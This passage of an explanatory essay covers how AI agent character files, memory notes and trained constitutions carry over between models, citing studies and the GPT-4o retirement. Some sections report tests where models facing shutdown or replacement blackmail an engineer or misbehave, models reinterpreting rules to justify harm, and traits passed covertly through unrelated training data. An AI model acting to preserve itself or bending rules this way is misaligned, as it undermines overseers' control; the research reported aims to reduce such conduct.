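Each input lies between 0 and 1. For a character file, Tallam suggests 1.00 for rate of change, 0.50 for influence, 0.95 for reversibility and 1.00 for visibility, which gives a score of 0.02. For memory, the values in the same order are 0.70, 0.80, 0.35 and 0.55, which give a score of 0.61. Tallam picked these values to illustrate the argument, so the difference between the scores isn't a finding. The argument is still plausible. A character file changes easily, but anyone can read it and restore it, whereas accumulated notes can alter an agent's conduct without any one note looking important.

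This limits what a locked file can achieve. In Hermes, the agent writes only the memory files, so the character text can't drift, but the notes in those files can still change how the agent behaves. On Cloos and colleagues' island, an agent that had noted that jumping was useless never climbed onto a platform, and locking SOUL.md would not have prevented that.

A lock also preserves mistakes. Suppose the line about wariness makes Ana's session query every receipt, including the ones she scanned herself. The session is well placed to notice that it has asked forty pointless questions and propose a narrower line. If it can't edit the file, each new session will start asking again until Ana fixes the line herself. *Living constitutions* (2026) describes the same tension in the documents that govern national AI models, which become ineffective if they change too easily but eventually misrepresent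 the people they are meant to represent if they never change.

Letta, a company that builds agents with long-term memory, wants agents to be able to revise how they understand themselves, but not to abandon core commitments just because a user pushes them to. This is reasonable, but it leaves the agent to judge whether it is learning or giving in. If Ana says "just enter it" for a month and the agent starts to comply, the change could look like either one from inside a session.

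For most people, the best arrangement is probably for the agent to add facts to its memory freely but get the user's approval for changes to its character. Approval works best when the user can compare each proposed edit with both yesterday's file and the original. Each edit may be a small and sensible change to yesterday's file, such as an exception to the character's wariness for claims under €20, then one for claims from relatives, then one for evenings when Ana is in a hurry. Only a comparison with the original, of the kind that *MicroVerse* keeps for every agent, would show her that hardly any wariness is left.

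## Giving the same file to a different model

Suppose the company behind Ana's model withdraws it. She picks another in her agent's settings, and the next session loads the same SOUL.md and the same notes through the same program. But the new model has different weights, which determine how the session responds to that text.

Giving the file to a different model is a harder test than reloading it into the same one. The old model may have been careful with dates and reluctant to guess because of its training, so nobody needed to write those habits down. A new session on the same weights still has them, but a different model falls back on its own habits wherever the file doesn't describe how to behave.

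A character file is also partly a list of corrections to one model. If the old model tended to flatter, Ana may have added a blunt line against flattery and strengthened it until it worked. A model that is already curt could become rude if it follows the same line.

To separate the file's effect from the model's, Ana would need to run both models with and without it.

### Three models under pressure to break a rule

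In *Towards Identity-Preserving LLM Agents under Model Transition*, Kang, Hsu and colleagues gave the same file to GLM-5.3-Flash, Gemma 4 31B and DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash. The file described a workplace assistant that treats rules as non-negotiable and pressure as "a signal, not a command", and it included three memories. In the first, the agent refused a manager's request to skip a verification step. In the second, a colleague said that everyone bypassed a review, and the agent confirmed that the policy required the review. In the third, the agent completed its documentation despite time pressure.

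The test used twelve scenarios from regulated fields, each in eight versions. The versions varied the pressure (none, urgency, a manager's insistence, or an argument that the rule didn't apply) and whether the prompt included an explicit order to comply. The researchers first asked the agent how it would handle a conflict between policy and pressure. They then presented the scenario with a list of options and challenged the agent's choice. A judge model compared the agent's final choice with the options the benchmark lists as compliant. Each of the three models ran every version five times under each of four conditions, for a total of 5,760 runs.

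| Model | Compliance without the file | Compliance with the file | Effect of the file, in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM | 94.0% | 93.8% | −0.2 (−2.9 to +2.3) |
| Gemma | 91.2% | 97.1% | +5.8 (+3.3 to +8.7) |
| DeepSeek | 93.3% | 94.5% | +1.2 (−2.1 to +4.8) |

The file prevented about two thirds of Gemma's violations and had no detectable effect on the other two models. All three already scored high without the file, partly because those runs still included the scenario's rules. GLM could have gained at most 6 points. In Babu and colleagues' experiment, the guardian policy did carry over between models, but it had much more room to change the receivers' choices.

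The file didn't make the models more alike. Their compliance rates spanned 2.8 points without it and 3.3 points with it, and Gemma went from the lowest rate to the highest. If Ana's agent had moved from GLM to Gemma, its compliance rate would have been 2.6 points below the old agent's without the file and 3.3 points above it with the file. Ana might welcome the higher compliance, but the new agent would have resembled the old one slightly less than without the file.

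Kang and colleagues count moves to Gemma as cases in which the file outweighs the model, because the file's effect on Gemma was larger than Gemma's distance from the other models. This shows that Gemma responded strongly to the file, but not that the file gave Gemma the old agent's degree of caution.

With the file loaded, Gemma differed significantly from both GLM and DeepSeek, while repeats of the same model differed by at most 0.8 points. These results are fairly fragile. The 3.3-point gap between Gemma and GLM is about 16 runs in 480, and all the runs come from the same twelve scenarios. The interval for the gap between Gemma and DeepSeek starts at 0.1 points, and the researchers didn't correct for the number of comparisons.

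GLM and DeepSeek differed by only 0.7 points, but the interval includes gaps of up to 3.5 points. Even two models that each comply 94% of the time might break different rules, and that difference would matter to Ana.

Every agent promised to comply. The judge rated the stated commitment at 4 or 5 out of 5 in every run, including those without the file, so the promises didn't reveal the differences in conduct. A question about a specific situation might reveal more, but the researchers didn't try one.

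One test added a paragraph telling the agent that its backend had been updated but its identity, values and experience were unchanged, and asking it to return to its documented identity if it noticed any drift. Compliance rose by 1.5 points for GLM and fell by 1.4 for Gemma and 0.6 for DeepSeek, but none of these changes can be distinguished from zero. A new model would have difficulty following this instruction because the file is its only record of how the old one behaved.

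The memories may have helped Gemma resist particular kinds of pressure. Its compliance with the rule rose by 10.0 points when someone argued that the rule didn't apply, but by only 2.5 when a manager insisted, even though the first memory is about refusing a manager. Each figure compares 120 runs with the file to 120 without, so the difference between them may be due to chance.

The researchers wrote this file themselves and gave the same version to every model. Ana's file would have developed through months of work with one model. Their results therefore can't show whether her file would transfer worse, because its corrections fit the old model's faults, or better, because it contains more specific guidance.

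### Direction, size and level

The same description can shift two models in the same direction but leave them at different levels. *Helpful assistant or fruitful facilitator?* (Luz de Araujo and Roth, 2024) tested seven older models with 162 one-line personas, such as an occupation, a religion or a political figure, and used 30 wordings of "helpful assistant" as a control.

A persona can have a similar effect, relative to other personas, in models from different companies. On questions about popular misconceptions, the atheist persona was among the ten most accurate in all seven models. On general knowledge, personas with more education did better on average.

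The level of caution depended more on the model than on the persona. One test asked about people in short scenes, and in half the cases the scene didn't contain the answer, so the correct reply was "unknown". A model that gave this reply more than half the time was too cautious. GPT-4 was too cautious under every persona, while Zephyr and the smaller of two Gemma models were too reckless under every one. Only GPT-3.5 shifted readily between the two, depending on the persona. Few of the personas imply anything about caution, so a description written to change it might have had more effect. Still, a line about wariness could make two models warier and leave one far less wary than the other.

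Small changes of wording also affected some models more than others. On attitude questionnaires, GPT-4 was three times as likely to refuse when its persona was a "homosexual person" as when it was a "gay person". A phrase that Ana chose because it worked on one model may have side effects on another.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *How Far Do Persona Effects Generalize in Language Models?*, measured how far one model's response to a persona predicts another's. They used seven pairs of small open models, each consisting of a model before and after its training as an assistant. For 57 attributes, from age to risk tolerance, they changed one statement about the persona and recorded how the model's choice between two answers shifted:

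```
log odds of A = ln(probability of A / probability of B)
effect        = log odds with persona 1 - log odds with persona 2
```

If a model chooses A 80% of the time when playing a risk-tolerant person and 50% of the time when playing a cautious one, the log odds are 1.39 and 0, so the effect is the difference, 1.39.

The researchers then asked how training changes these effects. In one model, OLMo-3, it changed them by different amounts. The first stage of training strengthened the effects for 157 of 171 combinations of attribute and task but weakened the effect of gender in all three tasks. Multiplying each combination's effect by its own number predicted OLMo-3's responses to new questions better than multiplying them all by the same number.

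Multipliers borrowed from another model didn't have this advantage. In 40 of the 42 possible transfers between the seven pairs, the borrowed pattern, rescaled to suit the new model, predicted worse than a single multiplier fitted to that model. It was significantly worse in 29 of these cases. A more flexible transfer method avoided significantly worse predictions but produced no significant gain. Zhou and colleagues conclude that persona effects can be predictable even when they don't transfer between models.

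That conclusion applies only to the pattern in how training alters persona effects. The effects themselves carried over better. When the researchers predicted one model's effects directly from another's, the median score was 0.47, on a scale where 1 is a perfect prediction and 0 is no better than assuming that personas change nothing. The old model's response to a description is therefore a useful but rough guide to the new model's.

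The experiment also suggests that testing lines separately can overstate their effect. When the researchers inserted a trait into a full profile of a person, it had only 2% to 10% of the effect it had alone. The models had no assistant training, so they may be worse at following a long description. Even so, if Ana tests her line about wariness on the new model, she should test it inside the whole file.

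A model that responds strongly to a persona doesn't necessarily portray it accurately. In a separate comparison with American survey data, the version of a model that responded more to personas matched real groups' answers worse in six of eight cases. Most of the extra error came from answers that were too extreme, and making the probabilities less extreme removed nearly all of it. Ana could see a similar problem if a very responsive model turned "wary" into constant suspicion.

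### Notes written by one model and read by another

A new model also receives the old one's notes. Goyal and Ray (2026), in *Does Your Agent's Memory Survive a Model Upgrade?*, tested how well facts survive the switch. They wrote 48 artificial histories with 160 questions each, and used invented codes as answers so that a model couldn't know them from training. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each turned the histories into memory, then answered questions from its own memory and the other's.

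The comparison covered four formats. A model could receive the full transcript, receive passages found by searching it, read notes (a prose summary), or look up facts in fixed fields, such as a project, the word "deadline" and a date.

| Memory | Correct answers when Llama reads it | Correct answers when Qwen reads it |
|---|---|---|
| Full transcript | 71.2% | 91.1% |
| Passages found by search | 53.5% | 56.5% |
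| Notes written by Llama | 37.6% | 33.9% |
| Notes written by Qwen | 47.5% | 47.2% |
| Fixed fields filled in by Llama | 84.6% | 98.8% |
| Fixed fields filled in by Qwen | 84.5% | 98.8% |

With fixed fields, it made almost no difference which model had written the memory. With notes, Qwen scored 13.3 points lower using Llama's than using its own, while Llama scored 9.9 points higher using Qwen's. Goyal and Ray had predicted that changing the writer would lower scores with notes by more than 5 points on average, and by more than with fixed fields. Neither prediction held, because Qwen's loss and Llama's gain nearly cancelled out.

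The problem seems to be poor notes more than one model misunderstanding another's prose. Whichever model read Qwen's notes, it answered about 47% of questions correctly. In a preliminary check, Qwen's notes kept 85.6% of the necessary evidence, compared with 64.5% for Llama's. The researchers attribute about 80% of the notes' overall shortfall to problems that arose when a model wrote them. A partial attempt to rewrite the notes in the new reader's style recovered nothing.

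After an upgrade, a capable new model can therefore inherit gaps left by a weaker old one. Rewriting the inherited notes did not restore 90% of the new model's normal performance in any of the 48 histories. Going back to the original history did so in 34 of the 48 when Qwen did the rewriting, at a median cost of about $0.76. Llama failed every time because it ran out of space for its output. If Ana can safely keep the old conversations, she should do so at least until she has confirmed that the new model can use them.

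Changing the search software can also cause losses. Many agents find old notes by comparing embeddings, and embeddings from different models aren't compatible, even when they have the same length. In one experiment, converting only half of an index to a better embedding model raised accuracy by 5.0 points, while converting all of it raised accuracy by 11.9. The half-converted index still returned results, so nothing would have warned the user.

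The researchers designed the fixed fields around the kinds of facts in the histories, an advantage Ana's notes might not have. The fields also stored facts rather than stances such as caution. Even if a field set caution to "high", one model might check the friend's deduction and another might not.

Zhao and Zhao (2026), in *Runtime-Independent Persistent Agents*, moved a complete agent between systems. In their software, Enoch, an agent's identity, memory and program code persist, while the language model can be replaced. In one case, an established agent switched from GPT-5.6 Sol in OpenAI's Codex program to Claude Opus 5 in Anthropic's Claude Code. Its stored identity, its memory and the identifiers of 22 past tasks did not change.

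In another test, agents moved from Codex to a system called Muse and back. All five ordinary round trips succeeded on the first attempt under an operator's supervision. The agents kept their memories and finished a task they began before the move. But the task was simple arithmetic, and the researchers state that they haven't shown that an agent behaves the same way after a move.

Under their definition, an agent can change its manner and still be the same agent. This helps decide which of two copies may answer Ana's email, and Enoch blocks the old copy from restarting after a transfer. But the definition doesn't help Ana predict how the authorised copy will treat her friend's claim.

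### From GPT-4o to GPT-5

On 7 August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 in ChatGPT, a very large and uncontrolled change of model. *Your 5 is Not My 4o* (Lin, 2025) reports that the company presented GPT-5 as more capable and deliberately less sycophantic. Many users praised it, but others called it mechanical, rigid or condescending, and some described the loss of GPT-4o as grief.

Some users had tried to carry their assistant's manner over to a new model through written instructions. In *GPT5 has lost what makes GPT4 so special*, a thread on OpenAI's developer forum, one user complained that GPT-5 ignored custom instructions, which ChatGPT applies to every conversation. The user had asked for detailed paragraphs with titles and emojis and received three lines. That complaint would be easy to check from a transcript.

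Another user in the thread had named the assistant HAL and given it a code word, "T-Shirt", that started a familiar routine for designing shirts. Before the switch to GPT-5, the user asked GPT-4o whether its memory and perspective would survive, and it assured them that both would. When the user later asked GPT-5 whether it remembered T-Shirt, it replied that most are made of cotton. It is unclear from the post whether the code word was in ChatGPT's saved memory or only in old conversations. If GPT-5 never received the code word, its reply isn't evidence of how it would have used it.

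Others missed things that are harder to put in a file. The thread's first poster described inside jokes, small rituals and a feeling of presence, and reported that GPT-5 could lose such details within an hour in the same conversation. Lin argues that months of use had made individual assistants so personal that even a fresh GPT-4o couldn't replace them.

Many complaints were about work. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) analysed 1,482 posts, of which about 13% mentioned a practical dependence on GPT-4o. Users had learned its quirks and built prompts and routines around its outputs, and they felt that the replacement had undone this effort. Prompts tuned this way are corrections that may not suit another model.

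OpenAI restored GPT-4o for paying subscribers within days. Platformer's *Three big lessons from the GPT-5 backlash* reports that chief executive Sam Altman also promised to raise usage limits for reasoning and to show which model had answered. Altman said it was a mistake to suddenly withdraw models that users depended on in their workflows.

The return was temporary, as OpenAI (2026) announced on 29 January that it would retire GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February but keep it available to developers for the time being. It said some subscribers had needed more time to move uses such as generating creative ideas to other models. Techzine's *OpenAI to kill off GPT-4o, along with other legacy models* reports that the company considered the retirement viable because of improvements in GPT-5.1 and GPT-5.2. PulseAugur's machine-written summary, *OpenAI retires GPT-4o and older models from ChatGPT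 on Feb 13, 2026*, adds that feedback about GPT-4o's warmth had influenced the newer models' personality and customisation features.

OpenAI also pointed out that few people still used the old model, just 0.1% of users on any given day according to The Decoder's *OpenAI is retiring GPT-4o and three other legacy models tomorrow* (2026). This is weak evidence that the newer models had taken over GPT-4o's character. OpenAI had restored GPT-4o only for paying subscribers, so if the figure counts all users, most of them may not have had access to it. People may also have stopped using it because they preferred a different character or a more capable model.

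According to OpenAI's *Retiring GPT-4o and other ChatGPT models*, the company removed GPT-5.1, one of the replacements for GPT-4o, from ChatGPT on 11 March 2026, less than four weeks after it removed GPT-4o. A user who had rewritten their instructions for GPT-5.1 would have had to test them again on another model.

### What the users' reports can show

Such reports are good evidence that a change of model mattered to people, and suggest which traits to test. They are much weaker evidence of how much the models differed, because the users knew about the change. Someone who has just lost a familiar assistant may read an ordinary short reply as cold. The communities of people with AI partners mentioned earlier also reported personality changes when the model version had stayed the same.

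Anger at OpenAI may also have influenced the reports. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) sorted roughly 57,400 posts from the campaign to keep GPT-4o by theme. Posts about the company's response and trustworthiness made up about 15%, slightly more than posts about users' experiences with GPT-4o. A person who felt cheated had a reason to judge the new model harshly and more reason than a satisfied user to post about it.

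Several things went wrong at once, and users didn't always separate them. *Three Years of r/ChatGPT* (2026) labelled posts from the period of the GPT-5 complaints and found frustration with a version of the product in 12.2%, dissatisfaction with the removal of GPT-4o in 11.3%, and missing conversations in 7.6%. An assistant that has lost its records will seem like a stranger even if its manner is the same. ChatGPT had also begun to choose a model for each request, so two replies from "GPT-5" may have come from different models.

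Specific claims are more useful than general impressions. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026) paraphrases a user who had valued GPT-4o's critiques of fiction because it noticed symbolism and irony without prompting. The user complained that GPT-5 had clearly only pretended to read a story. Anyone with the story and the reply could check that complaint. *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) includes a comment that compares GPT-4o to "a friend of my heart", a relationship that an outsider can't measure from a transcript.

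Some users posted screenshots of both models' answers to the same question. Screenshots are more reliable than memory, but the users chose which examples to post and knew which model wrote each answer. GPT-4o's return allowed another informal comparison. Lin quotes a user who lost the desire to chat with GPT-5 and felt moved again when GPT-4o came back. An effect that disappears and returns with the model is stronger evidence than a single complaint, though relief at having GPT-4o back could have produced the same feeling.

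Researchers have only recently begun to test users' claim that the newer models were colder. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026), a clinical assessment of several GPT generations whose title contradicts that claim, reports that no earlier published study had tested it.

The complaints are also mostly about tone. Few people would have noticed if GPT-5 had checked fewer doubtful claims than GPT-4o, so the lack of complaints about caution is no evidence that caution carried over.

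A blind comparison would give better evidence about both. While both models are available to developers, someone could load the same file and notes into each, send them the same messages, and hide the models' names from the people rating the replies. Ana could do this on a small scale before her old model becomes unavailable, with a friend to shuffle the replies and a log of what each session looked up.

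## Reading a character document compared with being trained on it

A character file affects a session only while the program keeps supplying it. A developer who can change a model's weights can instead turn the file into training data. For example, the developer could put Ana's line about unchecked claims in a model's system prompt, send the model a few thousand varied requests, and save the replies. The developer would then delete the line from every saved conversation and train the model to give the same replies without it. If this works, the model will look up the friend's deduction even when its prompt doesn't mention wariness.

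The model being trained may never see the document. It learns only from the saved replies, so this training can't teach it a trait that those replies don't show.

### Context distillation

Askell, Bai and colleagues (2021), in *A General Language Assistant as a Laboratory for Alignment*, introduced this method and called it context distillation. They had turned a plain language model into an assistant with a 4,600-word prompt of fourteen invented conversations, in which the assistant was always polite, helpful and accurate. The prompt probably took up more than half of their models' context window.

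Training directly on the fourteen conversations would have taught the model something different. Askell and colleagues illustrate this with a list of the numbers from 1 to 63. With that list in its prompt, a model predicts 64 next. If the model is trained on the list instead, it doesn't predict 64 at the start of a new text, though it quickly continues the sequence if someone begins to count. Similarly, a model trained on the text of a SOUL.md might get better at writing such files without behaving as the file describes.

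Context distillation instead trains the model to match, without the prompt, the probabilities that the original model gives with it:

```
L(θ) = D_KL( p0(X | C) || pθ(X) )
```

Here C is the prompt, X is text from a large general collection, p0 is the original model and pθ is the model in training. D_KL, the Kullback-Leibler divergence, measures how far the second set of probabilities is from the first, and is 0 when they are identical.

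Suppose the original model looks up a doubtful deduction 90% of the time with Ana's line in its prompt and 50% of the time without it. At the start of training, the divergence for this choice is 0.9 × log2(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 × log2(0.1/0.5), or about 0.53. It reaches 0 when the model looks up 90% of such deductions without the line. The divergence would rise again if the model looked up all of them, so context distillation copies the prompt's failures along with its successes.

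On many of the researchers' tests, the distilled models did about as well as the prompted ones. People who compared the replies preferred the prompted model about 53% of the time, so the distilled model may have been slightly worse. Askell and colleagues suggested that repeated distillation might give a model something like a long-term memory or "pseudo-identity".

*Learning by Distilling Context* (2022) extended the method by using separate prompts for the teacher, which produces the examples, and the student, which learns from them. The teacher could work through a problem step by step, and the student learned to give the final answer directly. According to *Efficient Knowledge Injection in LLMs via Self-Distillation* (2024), Choi and colleagues also distilled short persona prompts.

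To find out what training adds to a description, researchers need a control that has the same information without the training. *When Can an AI Agent Serve as a Model of Human Psychopathology?* (2026) calls this control a told copy. It is the model as it was before the training, with the training examples or an account of the training in its context. If the trained model changes and the told copy doesn't, the training had an effect that reading those texts did not.

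### Open Character Training

AI companies train characters into their assistants but don't publish the full method. In *Open Character Training* (2025), Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues built an open version and used it to train eleven personas, including sarcastic, loving and malicious ones, into Llama 3.1 8B, Qwen 2.5 7B and Gemma 3 4B.

The first step was to write a constitution for each persona, a list of about ten first-person statements. One statement for the humorous persona is that it is not afraid to tease gently.

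A larger model, GLM-4.5-Air, then answered a set of requests in character, with the constitution in its system prompt. The small model answered the same requests without the constitution. The researchers trained the small model on these pairs of replies with direct preference optimisation, which makes the larger model's reply more likely and the small model's original reply less likely. Unlike ordinary context distillation, this gives the small model examples to avoid as well as examples to imitate.

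In the last stage, which the researchers call introspection, the partly trained model wrote about itself. It produced 10,000 replies to prompts such as a request for a long biography, and 2,000 conversations in which it played both sides. One Llama model, trained to be nonchalant, explained that its name was short for "Low-key Language Assistant Meta AI". The researchers then trained the model on all of these texts.

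In Babu and colleagues' experiment, models' descriptions of their native dispositions had no useful effect when placed in another session's prompt. Maiya and colleagues' results suggest that self-descriptions can be useful as training data. However, the models that wrote them already had an assigned persona, and descriptions of assigned characters had also worked as prompts.

Maiya and colleagues tested how robust each persona was by adding instructions to 500 requests telling the model to drop any role-play and answer as its real self. They then used a separate classifier to predict the persona from each reply. Models that had the persona only in their system prompt often went back to sounding like a generic assistant. Activation steering, which adds a fixed pattern to the model's internal activity, preserved the persona much better than prompting in Llama and Gemma but worked poorly in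 Qwen. The trained models stayed in character most reliably overall.

This test puts prompted models at a disadvantage, because a model that is assigned a role and then told to stop role-playing may just be following the newer instruction. A user who wants the character would have no reason to give that instruction. Still, the result shows that training changed how the models behave when they are asked to be themselves.

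Another test resembled drift in a long conversation. The original model answered a request as an ordinary assistant, and the trained model then received the message "Tell me more". The classifier's F1 score, which combines precision and recall into a number from 0 to 1, measures how recognisable the persona was in the second reply. Adding the introspection stage to training raised the score from 0.79 to 0.95 for Llama, from 0.66 to 0.86 for Qwen and from 0.84 to 0.95 for Gemma. The full training evidently made the persona less dependent on earlier replies in the same voice, but the researchers didn't report a prompted model's score on this test.

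They also had a judge model choose the more coherent of two replies in the same persona. The table shows how often the judge preferred the fully trained model.

| Compared with | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen 2.5 7B | Gemma 3 4B |
|---|---|---|---|
| The constitution as a system prompt | 89.2% | 93.4% | 56.5% |
| Activation steering | 78.4% | 94.4% | 82.1% |
| Training without introspection | 77.0% | 75.4% | 87.9% |

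Prompted Gemma did almost as well as trained Gemma, apparently because it exaggerated its personas less than the other two prompted models. The judge, GLM-4.5-Air, also wrote the replies that the trained models learned to imitate, so its judgements may be biased towards those models.

Training also made the three models more alike. The researchers repeatedly gave each model two traits and told it to adopt one without naming its choice, then ranked about 150 traits by how often the model expressed them. The average correlation between the models' rankings was 0.44 before training and 0.87 after all three had learned the loving persona. In Kang and colleagues' test, three models given the same file still differed as much as before in their compliance with rules. The comparison is loose, because Maiya's models also shared a teacher and the two experiments measured different things.

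Most of this evidence concerns tone. When asked where to buy steroids, the sarcastic, caring and poetic versions of Llama all avoided helping, each in its own voice. The researchers say their training changes manner more than content. They didn't test whether a trained persona acts differently when it has files to edit or emails to check. All three models are small and predate 2026, and current models may hold a prompted character better.

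### What Anthropic intends and what it has measured

Anthropic publishes a constitution for its Claude models, a long prose document about their values and character. The company's announcement, *Claude's new constitution*, describes the document as the final authority on how Claude should be and behave. Anthropic has Claude use the constitution to write training data, including texts that teach its content, conversations where it might be relevant, and replies that fit its values. Claude also ranks possible replies, and all of this can be used to train future versions.

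Anthropic explains its reasons at length in the constitution because it expects a model that understands them to judge new situations better than one that has only learned rules. This is the company's hope for the document, and it warns readers to keep in mind the gap between intention and reality. It also notes that some specialised models don't fully fit the constitution.

Lambert's *An Introduction to Character Training* reports that in late 2025, Claude models began to mention a similar document, a "soul document" that Anthropic had never announced. A researcher extracted long passages of it from a model, and Anthropic then confirmed that it had trained models on it. This shows that training can leave a model able to recite a document that isn't in its prompt, but not that the model acts on the document.

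*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) reports measurements from Anthropic. The main tests put a model in a fictional situation where acting unethically would serve its goals. For example, an agent learns that the engineer responsible for its upcoming shutdown is having an affair, and it could blackmail him.

The researchers first trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 similar situations in which the model had behaved well. This lowered the average misconduct rate only from 22% to 15%. They then added a passage about honesty, established rules and human decisions to the system prompt, generated new replies, and removed the passage before training on them. Training on replies generated with the best version of the passage lowered the rate to about 3%. Both sets of replies showed good conduct, but the second set more often explained the ethical reasons for it.

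The researchers got a similar improvement from much less data, and from situations less like the test. The data consisted of conversations in which a user faces an ethical problem and the model gives advice. Claude wrote a first reply and then rewrote it with the relevant part of the constitution in its context. The rate of misconduct was 19% when the researchers left out the rewriting, compared with about 1% when they included it. The constitution therefore had a measured effect even though the model was trained only on the finished replies.

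Training on the document's content also helped. Kutasov and colleagues trained a model on generated texts about the constitution and stories about AIs that behave well, none of which were about blackmail. The model's blackmail rate fell from 65% to 19%.

To check whether models had merely memorised the constitution, the researchers compared their factual knowledge of it with their behaviour. Models that knew it better also gave better answers to open questions and blackmailed less. This is encouraging, but the models were trained on different amounts and mixtures of text, which could have improved knowledge and behaviour separately.

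Another result suggests that the models had not fully adopted the character. They answered "what do you think" and "what does Claude think" differently, and Claude Opus 4.5 still did so. In one scenario about sabotaging cancer research, Sonnet 4 behaved considerably worse when the prompt gave the AI a name other than Claude. Naming an agent in a SOUL.md might therefore weaken some of the model's existing dispositions, although a name may have a different effect in a working assistant's file than in a dramatic test story.

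These figures come from Anthropic's tests of its own models, mostly Sonnet 4 and Haiku 4.5, and none of them compares training on the constitution with putting it in the prompt. Anthropic credits the methods with much of the improvement from Claude Opus 4 to Opus 4.5, but it also changed other parts of its training between those models, so the improvement doesn't measure the constitution's effect alone.

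### Examples that fit more than one character

Good examples can teach a model the wrong disposition because they usually fit more than one. If a model sees Ana's old assistant check ten figures from her friend, it could learn to check unverified claims, to distrust friends, or to look up all numbers.

Li, Wichers and colleagues (2026), in *Model Spec Midtraining*, tested whether a document can determine which lesson a model learns. They trained two copies of Llama 3.1 8B, each on texts about a different value statement. One statement attributed a set of cheese preferences to a liking for affordable things, and the other attributed the same preferences to a liking for American culture. They then trained both copies on identical conversations containing only the cheese preferences. The first copy came to prefer cheaper options in art, transport and fashion, and the second took more pro-American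 positions on politics and culture.

The same combination also reduced more serious misbehaviour. In tests like Anthropic's, where an agent learns that it may be replaced, Qwen2.5 32B behaved badly 68% of the time and Qwen3 32B 54% of the time. Training on the documents first and the examples afterwards lowered the rates to 5% and 7%. Training on examples with written-out reasoning, but no documents, lowered them to 48% and 14%. With far more examples, Qwen3 did about as well without the documents.

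Li and colleagues also compared ways of writing the document. After training on bare rules, Qwen2.5 reinterpreted a rule to justify a harmful action in 20% of cases. Adding more detailed rules reduced this to 12%, and explaining the reasons behind the rules reduced it to 2%. Ana could also explain why she wants figures checked, but Li and colleagues didn't test whether explanations help as much in a prompt.

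*Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) proposes using the document even earlier, during the first and largest stage of training. A language model with a constitution in its prompt writes short first-person reflections on ordinary texts, and the developers insert these reflections into the texts. The model being trained would then learn the persona alongside its general knowledge, and later training would only have to connect the assistant to that persona.

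### Persona vectors

Researchers with access to a model's activations can look for a trait inside the network. A persona vector is the direction in which the activations change when the trait is present. Lambert describes how to find one. A language model reads a description of the trait, such as wariness, and writes prompts that encourage it and prompts that suppress it. The researchers record the activations for both kinds of reply and subtract the averages:

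```
v = mean(activations with the trait) - mean(activations without it)
```

The Assistant Axis is a difference of the same kind, with the default persona in place of a single trait. To strengthen the trait, a researcher adds a multiple of v to the activations while the model writes:

```
h becomes  h + α · v
```

A negative α weakens the trait. According to Lambert, the trait's strength rises almost linearly with α. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) adds that a negative α can suppress an unwanted trait introduced by training, and that the same vectors can be used to monitor a model.

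If Ana's assistant ran on an open model, a researcher could use a vector to measure how much of its wariness the file restores. In an invented example, the old session's replies average 5.0 along this vector, while a new session's replies average 2.5 without the file and 4.5 with it. The file would then have closed 80% of the gap between the old session and a new one without the file.

This would avoid the need for a judge, but it shares a weakness with questionnaires. The vector comes from replies given when the model is prompted to be wary, so it may capture talk about being wary as well as the habit of checking. Ding and colleagues moved a drifted model back along the Assistant Axis without making it sound more like the assistant, so a good reading on the vector doesn't guarantee that the model will behave as described.

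Steering can also exaggerate a trait. When Maiya and colleagues steered Llama to be sarcastic about vaccines, its reply included capital letters and a very long hyphenated insult. The version trained to be sarcastic mocked the user in normal sentences.

Persona vectors may help explain what prompting and training have in common. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* (2026) describes an experiment by Blank and colleagues in which a steering vector reproduced most of the effect of a teacher's system prompt. A student trained on the teacher's output then learned a vector that pointed in a similar direction. At least for simple traits, a prompt and training on the output it produces may change a model's behavior in the same way, though only training changes the weights.

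### Traits that pass through unrelated data

In subliminal learning, a student model acquires a teacher model's trait from training data that never mentions it. In an example from *Cross-Trait Transfer in Subliminal Learning* (2026), a teacher with the line "My favorite color is emerald" in its system prompt writes sequences of numbers. A student trained on those numbers, without seeing the line, becomes more likely to answer "emerald" when asked for its favourite colour.

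Cloud and colleagues, who discovered the effect, removed explicit references to the trait from the data, so the student couldn't have picked it up by reading. Someone who inspected the numbers would find nothing about colours. This data is the reverse of a character file that describes a trait without producing it.

Cloud and colleagues found no transfer between models that started training from different random weights. *Subliminal Learning is Non-Semantic Distillation* (2026) argues that shared starting weights are necessary because odd patterns in the numbers correspond to the same preference only in a student with the same internal structure.

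In *Tracing Subliminal Learning Through Pretraining*, Tang, Anand and Paulo (2026) found that transfer can happen without them but is usually much weaker. They gave small models a preference for an animal, trained other models on numbers the first models wrote, and compared these students with controls trained on numbers from unbiased models. All rows of the table except the last cover Pythia models with 160 million weights. The right-hand column includes only students that beat every control.

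| What teacher and student share | Students that beat every control | Median rise in the animal's probability |
|---|---|---|
| The same model | 97% | 35.3 points |
| Starting weights, but not the order of training data | 47% | 6.0 points |
| Order of training data, but not starting weights | 16% | 1.9 points |
| Neither | 19% | 0.8 points |
| Different model families (Pythia and OLMo) | 14% | 2.5 points |

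Starting weights don't always matter this much. Among the OLMo models, students that shared only the training text with their teacher gained slightly more than students that shared only the starting weights (3.4 points versus 2.1). Students that were the same model as their teacher again gained the most (9.6 points).

Much of the signal may lie in the overall frequencies of the teacher's numbers. When Tang and colleagues replaced the numbers in the data with random ones that kept only those frequencies, 40% to 92% of the transfer remained in Pythia, but only 5% to 36% in OLMo.

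This finding doesn't show that Ana's assistant could pass on its wariness through her receipts. The transfer requires training, and these experiments measured how likely a small model was to name an animal. *Subliminal Learning Crosses Modalities* points out that such tests can't distinguish a preference for owls from a tendency to think of them. The finding matters more to a developer who trains one model on another's output, because reading that output won't reveal every trait it could pass on, particularly if both models have the same origin.

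A developer might also train each new model on the previous model's output, as an agent might summarise yesterday's summary. In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether tendencies such as sycophancy grow over repeated rounds of this training, and found that they usually changed little.

### What training costs

Training for one trait can change others. In *Training language models to be warm and empathetic makes them less reliable*, Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher (2025) had the replies in 1,617 real conversations rewritten in a warmer tone with the same content. They trained five models, from Llama 8B to GPT-4o, on the rewritten replies and asked them factual and medical questions with known answers.

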